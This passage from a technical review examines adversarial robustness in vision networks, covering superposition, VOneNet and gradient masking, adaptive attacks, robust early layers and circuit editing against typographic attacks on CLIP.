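Stevinson and colleagues then placed bottlenecks in vision transformers, just before the layer that scores the ten categories of CIFAR-10. For the categories not directly involved in an attack, they compared the attack's effects in the bottleneck with its pattern at the input. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the correlation was 0.78 for a bottleneck of two numbers and 0.30 for one of ten. This agrees with the theory's prediction that overlap ties a change in one category to changes in others. A ResNet-50 and a third type of network showed the same trend.

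The accuracy figures fit the theory less well. They cover adversarial attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255, with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise for comparison.

| Width of bottleneck | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

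Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, because a wider bottleneck helps with corrupted images but hardly at all with attacked ones. But judging by the same figures, superposition in the bottleneck doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When the bottleneck has ten numbers for ten categories, the category directions no longer have to overlap, yet the attacks still nearly always work. Relative to clean accuracy, the widest network is less robust than the narrowest, at 15 per cent compared with 20. (An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite trend, but for that version the researchers added the bottleneck to an already trained transformer.) Superposition in the transformer's other layers could still be responsible, but the researchers didn't vary it in this experiment.

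Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The earlier version of their paper includes an example that shows it isn't, a network that adds two numbers and wraps round at a fixed total, like the hours on a clock. The network represents the numbers with sines and cosines in directions at right angles, so its features are not in superposition, but PGD could still fool it. The toy edge detector from earlier has no other features to interfere with it, and changing each pixel by 0.03 can still shift its sum by 0.18.

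The largest possible shift in a first-layer neuron depends only on its own weights and the attacker's budget, and would be the same if every other neuron in the layer were deleted. So superposition cannot directly explain why a first-layer neuron is fragile. It can help explain why neurons that take input from the first layer are fragile, and perhaps why training gave the first-layer neuron its weights.

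### Robust training can add features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer uses its features. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many images, the effective number of features is

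$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

If four features have equal shares of the activation, $F$ is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, $F$ is only 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons and treat a result above 1 as superposition.

Bereska and colleagues trained small networks against PGD on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. When the networks had to distinguish only two categories, the effective number of features rose to as much as double. With ten categories, it fell by up to 60 per cent, particularly in early layers. On digits, single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while one with little has to drop some.

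Both effects appeared within a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to half in the first layer and first stage, left it about the same in the middle, and increased it up to fourfold in the last two stages. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase in the last stages disappeared, and the reduction in the early layers was smaller.

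These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. Sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories is hard for a ResNet-18, so Bereska and colleagues' account would predict a reduction there. The two studies also measured different things. The effective number of features doesn't measure how much the features overlap. A network can store more features without becoming more fragile if it arranges them well, as the opposite pairs showed.

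The ResNet-18 result is some of the best evidence that robust training simplifies a vision network's first layers, but it doesn't show why. The network may have reduced the overlap between its early features, or it may have stopped detecting fine textures that an attacker can easily imitate. Bereska and colleagues lean towards something like the second explanation but offer it only as a possibility.

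### Brittle patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea that networks rely on patterns an attacker can easily imitate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that many faint patterns in photographs help to predict the category, although people don't notice them. A network that learns these "non-robust features" classifies ordinary photographs well, but a small change to the pixels can replace one such pattern with another. On this view, the network responds correctly to a pattern the attacker has added.

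The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a classifier entirely on pictures that look mislabelled. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an existing classifier would assign it to the next category on the list, and labelled it with that category. A picture that any person would call a bird, for example, was labelled "cat". The new classifier still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so those made to the bird pictures must have contained real information about cats.

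Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and got 24 or 33 per cent accuracy, depending on the type of budget, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. He then designed attacks to fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These attacks fooled their target more than 98 per cent of the time, but fooled a newly trained network less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 52 or 83 per cent for ordinary PGD. When he used them in the mislabelling experiment, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to about 3 per cent. So at least some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network and contain no useful pattern.

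Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel on this task. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every image after changes of 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also argued that the failure of Nakkiran's attacks to transfer supports the link they had drawn between transfer and real features.

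Superposition is compatible with both positions, since one account concerns the information in the data and the other concerns how a network stores it. If many networks learned the same brittle patterns and arranged them similarly, attacks would transfer between them, whereas an arrangement found in only one network would produce attacks that don't transfer, like Nakkiran's.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts in the same kind of toy network Gorton and Lewis used. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer to store and less superposition. The design largely guarantees this result. At the highest sparsity tested, the attacker's budget is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value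 a weak feature can take, so no network could reliably recover those features under attack. Elimadi also tested only sparsity levels at which robust training consistently drops extra features. The experiment shows that the proposed causal chain can occur, but we don't know how often it does in image classifiers.

The two accounts suggest different repairs for an early neuron. If an attack raises a line detector's activation by adding a faint but real line, the detector is working properly, and making it ignore faint lines may reduce accuracy. If the activation instead comes from dozens of unrelated colour and texture features, the detector is responding to the wrong things, and reducing the overlap between features should help. Early vision is a good place to find out which case is more common because researchers can specify what a line detector should respond to, but no published study appears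 to have done this.

### What isolation cuts away

If attacks work through interference, isolating a circuit may remove the routes an attacker would use. Nobody has measured this, so what follows is an inference from the arithmetic above.

In the earlier example of a target with 50 overlapping features, suppose each of those features is active in 1 per cent of photographs, independently of the others. In about 60 per cent of photographs, none of them is active, and a circuit that omits all 50 gives exactly the same reading as the full network. In most of the rest, only one is active, and the circuit is off by about 0.1. The circuit would therefore seem very faithful when tested on photographs. But if each nudge is capped at 0.2, an attacker can shift the full network's reading by 1.2 and the circuit's by only 0.2. The circuit then looks six times as safe as the neuron it came from, although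 the network itself has not changed.

The size of the effect should depend on what the researcher removes. Circuit pruning removes kernels. A kernel that reads a shared neuron carries both the target feature and the interference, so a circuit that keeps this kernel also keeps some of the attacker's routes. A circuit made of autoencoder features can leave out the interfering features, so it is more likely to look safe. The same problem affects neurons that respond to two unrelated things, because a subcircuit for one of them leaves out the path by which an attacker could use the other to activate the neuron.

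Rewriting a layer in terms of features doesn't seem to block attacks on its own. In Stevinson and colleagues' test on CLIP, replacing one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it restored the correct answer for only 1 or 2 per cent of the attacked images at three of the layers tested, and for 11 per cent at the last. But the autoencoder could use all 49,152 features in its dictionary, whereas an isolated circuit might keep a few dozen.

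Hadad and colleagues' patching test, in which only the parts outside the circuit process the attacked image, could reveal the missing routes. In the example, the circuit would read 1.0 too high because of interference that isolation had hidden. If a circuit resists attacks by itself but fails this test, it seems robust because the researcher removed those routes.

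## Can the first layers be built or trained to resist attacks?

Researchers have often changed a network's first layers directly rather than repairing an extracted circuit, either by replacing the layers with filters modelled on the brain or by training them against attacks. The best-known replacement, VOneNet, seemed in 2020 to make a network about as robust as adversarial training does, but it did much worse in later tests with larger attack budgets. Those tests also showed that noise inside a network can easily make an attack look weaker than it is.

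### Networks that resemble the visual cortex

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Many of its neurons respond to edges at one orientation, much like the Gabor filters in a network's first layer. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested whether networks that resemble V1 more closely are harder to attack. For each of 30 ImageNet classifiers, they measured how accurate it remained under weak attacks and how well its activations predicted the recorded responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85.

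Three of the 30 classifiers were adversarially trained, and these three predicted V1 best. Their training used no brain data, so training against attacks seems to make a network more like V1. The correlation between robustness and resemblance to V1, which was 0.73 without these three, might therefore arise because robustness produces the resemblance rather than the reverse. Testing whether the resemblance produces robustness requires building it into a network and measuring how well the network resists attacks.

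### A model of V1 as the first layer

Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of ResNet-50 with a 512-channel model of V1, which they called the VOneBlock. Its weights are fixed, like those of the hand-built curve detectors described earlier. They trained the remaining layers on ImageNet in the usual way.

The VOneBlock starts with Gabor filters, whose stripes fade out from the centre. If $x$ is the distance across the stripes and $y$ the distance along them, the weight at each point is proportional to

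$$\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi)$$

where $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\varphi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the pattern. Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's orientation, size and fineness at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys. The kernels are 25 pixels wide, compared with 7 in ResNet-50, which leaves room for much coarser stripes.

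Half of the channels imitate V1's simple cells and apply a ReLU to the filter's output. The other half imitate complex cells. Each combines the outputs $a$ and $b$ of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$C = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)}$$

When matching stripes in the image slide sideways, $a$ and $b$ vary like a cosine and a sine, so $C$ hardly changes. A complex cell therefore responds to stripes at its orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall.

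The last step adds noise. The number of times a real V1 neuron fires varies each time the same image appears, with a variance about equal to its mean. The VOneBlock imitates this by adding noise with variance $a$ to each activation $a$. Dapello and colleagues first scaled the activations so that their average was 0.324, the average number of spikes from a V1 neuron in 25 milliseconds. At that average activation, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, nearly twice the signal. The noise stays on during both training and use.

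### Large gains against very small attacks

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD at two strengths under each of three kinds of limit: the change to each pixel value (1/1020 or 1/255), the total length of the change (0.15 or 0.6), and the sum of the absolute changes (40 or 160). The table shows the average accuracy across all six attacks and the accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

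| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on adversarial noise and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| With the VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training on attacked images. It lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, compared with 13 for adversarial training, and it needed no attacks during training. Putting the VOneBlock in front of two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S, also made them more robust.

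But these attacks are tiny. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. RobustBench, a public benchmark for defences, caps changes to each pixel value at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, according to *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022). The adversarially trained network in the table was trained against changes of 4/255. Against changes of that size, VOneNet's accuracy fell nearly to chance. Dapello and colleagues estimate that it could withstand changes about four times as large as the standard network could, which is a real improvement but less than adversarial training achieves.

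### Removing one part at a time

Dapello and colleagues altered the VOneBlock in six ways and retrained the network each time to see which features of V1 mattered. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not from monkey data | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| No fine stripes | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
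| No coarse stripes | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| No noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

The noise matters far more than any other component. Without it, accuracy on attacked images is about 20.5 per cent, only 4 points above that of the standard ResNet-50. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of a standard ResNet-50, average accuracy on attacked and corrupted images rose by less than half as much as with the full VOneBlock.

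These results don't fit well with the idea that resembling V1 protects the network. Drawing the filter settings from monkey data made no measurable difference under attack. The networks with and without noise also predicted the recorded neurons about equally well, though one was far more robust. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the link between predicting neurons and resisting attacks unexplained.

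They also trained a network with noise and then switched the noise off before attacking it. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, apparently because its later layers had learned to cope with disturbed inputs. This benefit doesn't depend on confusing the attacker.

### How an attack can fail for the wrong reason

When a defence depends on noise, an attack may fail only because the noise disrupts its search for adversarial images. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to the attacker, for example because it is too small or too noisy, or points in the wrong direction. The adversarial images still exist, and a better search would find them.

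Suppose a first layer rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so an attack that doesn't use the gradient can still succeed.

Noise hides the gradient in a different way. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is +0.1, and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 each time the attacker computes it. PGD with a cap on each pixel uses only the sign, and a single computation gives the right sign 54 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Averaging 10 computations gives the right sign 62 per cent of the time, and averaging 100 gives it 84 per cent of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation. If $f_r$ is the network with a particular draw of noise $r$, the attacker uses

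$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

It is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a particular defence. An adaptive attacker facing the rounding layer could leave out the rounding when computing gradients, then test the resulting image on the real network.

To address this problem, Dapello and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at every step of PGD. They also checked that more steps made the attack stronger and that a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero. Either check can fail when gradients are masked. With changes capped at 1/255, tuning the step size and averaging up to 128 gradients lowered VOneNet's accuracy from 29 to 26 per cent, still far above the standard ResNet-50's 0.8 per cent. With VOneNet's noise switched off, an attack that searches along the boundary between categories gave nearly the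 same results as PGD. VOneNet's advantage against very small changes is therefore probably real.

### What stronger tests found

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock in front of a small network for CIFAR-10. They used a standard budget, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They attacked with PGD, using 10 averaged gradients, and with AutoAttack, a popular package that combines several gradient attacks with one that needs no gradients. For comparison, they built another front end from wavelets, which are fixed filters at several scales, derived from mathematics rather than monkey data.

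| Network | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so a score of 9.5 per cent is no better than guessing. But a standard network of this kind scores zero, and Su and Kempe conclude that the VOneBlock gives slight but real robustness. The wavelets did better with plain noise, which is further evidence that the details of V1 aren't essential. Averaging more than 10 gradients might lower the scores of both noisy networks further.

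Both noisy networks are more robust than the adversarially trained one under AutoAttack, but less robust under PGD. Since an attacker can use whichever method works better, each network's lower score is the better measure of its robustness.

AutoAttack is a poor test for noisy networks, partly because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, as *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out. A noisy network may misclassify an image once by chance and classify it correctly the next time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, had recommended it for randomised defences as well, using an average of 20 gradients.

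"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its score fell sharply when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, strengthening the attack in stages.

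| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Images designed on a version that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The evaluation used only 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but the drop is much larger than that. Attackers make mistakes too, and a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget.

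The defence had also seemed trustworthy because attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target category, as they do with many robust networks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a network can have interpretable gradients without being very robust. Similarly, a repaired edge detector with clean, readable weights could still be easy to attack.

Gradient masking can occur without noise or rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports an extreme case in a trained front end that is smooth throughout and has a skip connection, which should let gradients through easily. So anyone who replaces a network's first layers needs to test the new network with attacks designed for it.

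Zhang and colleagues recognise three approaches that have held up: adversarial training; certification, which proves a limit on what an attack can do; and randomised smoothing, which combines predictions on many noisy copies of an image, often around a thousand, to give a statistical guarantee. "Ensemble everything everywhere" had claimed 72 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues describe the claimed scores as close to or above the best at the time, which suggests that the 2024 record was near that figure. Adversarial training had therefore improved well beyond the 46 per cent that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017, and the small network in Su and Kempe's comparison understates what it can do.

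Several groups have built on VOneNet. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a network with several V1 models, each suited to a particular attack or corruption, and another network trained jointly on ImageNet and macaque V1 recordings. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) defends the biological explanation of robustness and tests networks on corrupted images. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* uses VOneNets without noise for small images. This makes the networks easier to evaluate, but the noise gave the original VOneNet most of its resistance to attacks.

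### The brain's own neurons are sensitive

People who argue for copying the brain assume that its neurons are hard to attack. Guo, Dapello and colleagues tested this in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex and found that the neurons there were slightly more sensitive to attacks than those in adversarially trained networks.

Because an experimenter can't compute a gradient through a living brain, Guo and colleagues fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the responses at 21 recording sites in a monkey, then attacked this model. They showed the monkey the resulting images, refitted the model to the new responses and repeated the process over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of image changes of length 1 grew 2.7-fold.

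People could hardly see these smallest changes. When asked whether two briefly shown images were identical, they were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With changes of length 10, pictures from a site's least preferred category produced an average of 310 spikes per second, more than the 216 for its most preferred pictures.

The experiment weakens the hope that copying biological neurons more exactly will make networks more robust than adversarial training can. It doesn't directly test VOneNet, because the inferior temporal cortex is several stages beyond V1. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons, or that primate vision is less robust than people assume. If the brain does correct the errors, copying how it combines neurons may be more useful than copying what each neuron detects.

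### What adversarial training does to the first filters

Adversarial training also changes early vision, and the change is easy to understand in networks trained on handwritten digits. In Mądry and colleagues' robust network, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters do anything, and each has a single nonzero weight. With its bias and ReLU, such a filter subtracts a threshold from each pixel and replaces negative results with zero. If the threshold is 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 without changing the filter's output.

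*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) tried building such thresholds in. It replaced the first layer with two fixed channels, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\varepsilon))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to a pixel $x$. A later layer can subtract the second channel from the first. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives 0 for any pixel between 0 and 0.1, and 0.8 for any pixel between 0.9 and 1. An attack limited to $\varepsilon$ therefore can't change the result for a pixel that was originally fully black or fully white.

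This layer gave nearly the best known robustness against changes of 0.1 on digits, where most pixels are close to black or white, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A pixel in a photograph may well have a value of 0.5, and at that value the thresholds let the whole change through. Mądry and colleagues also tried and failed to build in by hand what their robust digit network had learned, without adversarial training. They were defending against changes of 0.3, which are much harder to resist.

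Even on digits, some of the apparent robustness may be gradient masking. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, so PGD gets no information about how to push it above. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found thresholding filters in a network trained with a cap on the change to each pixel, but not in networks trained with a limit on the total change. That network was also the only one that resisted gradient attacks well but did poorly against attacks that use only the network's decisions.

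Larger networks show a similar pattern. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* reports that models trained against attacks with a cap on the change to each pixel form early thresholding filters that can remove an attacker's changes. Robust ImageNet models also have more varied filters than standard ones. This is consistent with the finding that robust training can reduce the effective number of features in the first layers, since varied filters may still produce overlapping or rarely used activations.

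### Are robust early layers enough?

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) tested whether robust early layers could protect the rest of a network. To train parts of a ResNet differently on CIFAR-10, they trained the whole network, froze one part, then reset and retrained the other. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks with changes of up to 8/255. The fully adversarially trained network scored 48.4 per cent and the standard one scored zero.

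| Early part | Early part robust and frozen, rest retrained normally | Early part normal and frozen, rest retrained against attacks | Rest normal and frozen, early part retrained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.0% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Through stage 1 | 1.4% | 43.1% | 13.6% |
| Through stage 2 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Through stage 3 | 29.3% | did not learn | 45.8% |

Judging by accuracy, the very first layers are neither sufficient for robustness nor essential to it. Making the layers through stage 1 robust barely helps if the rest of the network is trained normally, and leaving them ordinary does little harm if the rest is trained to resist attacks.

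Bakiskan and colleagues emphasize the opposite because they judge the layers mainly by loss. When the layers through stage 1 are robust, the loss under attack falls from 38 to 20, but accuracy rises only to 1.4 per cent. The network still misclassifies nearly every image, but with less confidence. They also found that the share of the activations caused by an attack grows especially fast in the early layers of a standard network, and that adversarial training keeps this share small.

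Later layers still depend on the first layer they were trained with. When Bakiskan and colleagues used standard training to retrain only the first convolutional layer of a robust network, accuracy under attack fell from 48.4 to 14.1 per cent. Retraining only the normalisation layer that follows it lowered accuracy to 34.9 per cent. Zeise and Vlaar examine the role of these normalisation layers more closely in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*.

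The experiment in the last column comes closest to putting repaired early layers back into an existing model. Retraining everything through stage 2 recovered more than half of the robustness, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.5 to 52 per cent. Retraining stage 3 as well made the network nearly as robust as the fully trained one, with 79 per cent accuracy on clean images, but it changed most of the network's layers. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once and tested only with PGD, so small differences in the table mean little.

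Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern with larger groups of layers. On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early layers had been trained against attacks; retraining only the later layers did not make it robust. On ImageNet, the middle layers mattered as well. Both studies suggest that robustness requires changing layers well beyond the edge detectors.

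*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that robust early layers can guarantee the robustness of the whole network if they are "sufficiently connected" to the later ones. Normal training evidently didn't produce enough of this protection in Bakiskan and colleagues' networks. Early layers are hard to judge separately because they often keep nearly all the information in an image, so a later layer could in principle undo a bad representation. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, note that an earlier method for measuring each layer's contribution to vulnerability therefore treated any reversible layer as perfectly robust. They instead randomly project a layer's output to fewer dimensions to compare how well different layers prepare the image for a robust classifier.

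Researchers also disagree about how much ordinary attacks disturb the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel found that clean and attacked images produce clearly different activations after the first block of a ResNet-50. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that the early and middle layers of a ResNet-152 mostly still represent the original category. Both findings could be true if the early activations change noticeably but keep enough information to identify the object. An attacker can also target the earlier layers, as Zhang and colleagues did when they attacked the combined predictions of several layers.

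### Stopping the first layers early

One method makes the first layers more stable without using attacks, noise or a model of the brain. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a ResNet-18's activations on clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout training. In the first layers, the two sets of activations were most similar early in training and then diverged.

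Yang and colleagues therefore tried freezing the first layers early in training while the other layers kept training. They also tried resetting the first layers to their earlier weights later in training, then training those layers very slowly. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2% |
| Fixed Gabor filters | 37.5% |
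| VOneNet | 40.3% |
| First layers frozen early | 42.5% |
| First layers restored to earlier weights | 43.1% |

These gains may not extend to attacks. In Dapello and colleagues' experiments, removing the noise slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it by 30.6 points on attacked ones, while adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images and raised it on attacked ones. Encouragingly, when Siddiqui and Breuel reset individual early layers of a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10, the network often became significantly more robust to PGD. Running adaptive attacks on Yang and colleagues' networks would show whether early weights also help against an attacker.

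## Can removing or editing circuits make a whole model more robust?

Researchers have made whole trained models more robust by switching circuits off, but mainly against attacks that put misleading words in the picture. The evidence is weaker for small pixel changes, and most of it comes from removing or rescaling weights without first working out what they compute.

### Finding a circuit from example images

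Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, set out to find the circuit for a concept from a few dozen images of it. Their method, cross-layer attribution, scores the link from a neuron $m$ in one layer to a neuron $n$ in the next:

$$\text{score}(m,n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} |a_m(x)|\;\frac{\partial \|a_n(x)\|_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

Here $a_m(x)$ is the earlier neuron's activation on image $x$, $\|a_n(x)\|_2$ is the overall size of the later neuron's activation, and $N$ is the number of images. An earlier neuron scores highly only if it is active and changing it would change the later neuron. For example, an activation of 5 with a gradient of 0.01 gives a score of 0.05, while an activation of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.8 gives 0.4. ActGrad combines the same two quantities but scores kernels by their effect on one chosen neuron.

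The researcher decides how many neurons to keep in each layer. The method starts with the first-layer neurons that have the highest total scores, then picks the neurons in each later layer with the strongest links to those already chosen. It repeats the selection back and forth through the layers until the chosen neurons stop changing. Given 100 photographs of cars, it found all four neurons of a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand in InceptionV1, along with other neurons that respond to cars. Since a negative gradient gives a negative score, the method tends to leave out neurons that suppress the next layer.

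### Switching the circuit off

Rajaram and colleagues disable a circuit with a method they call edge pruning, which runs the model twice on the same image. They record every activation in the first run. In the second, they set the circuit's neurons in its first layer to zero, compute the next layer, and return all the neurons outside the circuit to their recorded values, so that only the circuit's own neurons in that next layer lose the input.

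A stronger version, circuit pruning, sets the circuit's neurons to zero in every layer and restores all the others to their original values. But restoring the other neurons erases any effect that earlier deletions had on them. If the rest of the model takes input only from the circuit's last layer, the result is the same as deleting the circuit's neurons in that layer alone.

Rajaram and colleagues tested edge pruning on pictures that each combine two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, on a plain background. They retrained InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such combinations and looked for each object's circuit in the last three layers. Pruning the tabby circuit lowered accuracy on combinations that included a tabby and slightly raised it on the others. Pruning the most active neurons had a much smaller effect, and pruning random neurons or those with the largest weights had almost none.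 After they removed the sports-car circuit, the model still recognised the loafer in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, but it was about equally likely to choose any of the combinations that included a loafer.

### Traffic lights with the wrong label

Rajaram and colleagues then used circuit pruning to defend CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The task was to tell red traffic lights from green ones when words in the picture named the opposite colour. They used 50 images to find a circuit that detects the words, and tried circuits of several sizes in three of CLIP's layers. Pruning 6 per cent of the connections in one layer raised accuracy on the attacked images from 3 to 87 per cent.

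Guessing between two colours would give 50 per cent, so the original CLIP must have followed the words almost every time. The edited model could evidently still detect the colour of the light. But Rajaram and colleagues don't report its accuracy on pictures without misleading words, so we don't know whether the edit made CLIP worse at classifying those. They also don't compare the edit with removing random neurons from CLIP, though their controls on the combined pictures make it likely that the choice of neurons mattered.

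### Circuits made of connections

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Vi-CD, selects connections instead of neurons. It applies to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a running list of numbers for each patch. Attention heads move information between patches, and other blocks, called MLPs, process each patch separately. Both add their results to the running lists, so a later block $v$ receives a sum of contributions from earlier blocks $u$. This makes it possible to replace one contribution at a time:

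$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right]$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of block $u$ on the original photograph, and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its contribution on the copy with the object erased. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Żukowska and colleagues test each connection in turn and drop it if replacing it barely changes the score for the correct category. To save time, they treat all the attention heads in a layer as receiving the same input.

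In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections recognised their categories almost perfectly. They were about a tenth the size of equally accurate circuits from the best gradient-based method. This test has the same weakness as the one for certified circuits, since it uses only images of the circuit's own category.

To find the circuit behind a text attack, Żukowska and colleagues use the photograph with a word on it as $x$ and the same photograph without the word as $\tilde{x}$. They don't delete the resulting circuit. For each component, they average the difference that the word makes to the activation, which gives a direction $v$, and subtract that direction from the component's activation $h$:

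$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

If $h$ is $(3, 4)$, $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and the strength $\alpha$ is 1, the result is $(0, 4)$. If $h$ is $(-3, 4)$, it stays the same, because the activation doesn't point in the direction of the attack.

The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over the attack words. An attack succeeds if CLIP's answer is the written word.

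| Text used | Accuracy without text, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0%, 55.8% | 34.7%, 50.0% | 39.1%, 2.8% |
| Many small words | 57.1%, 55.7% | 34.7%, 49.1% | 39.4%, 1.6% |
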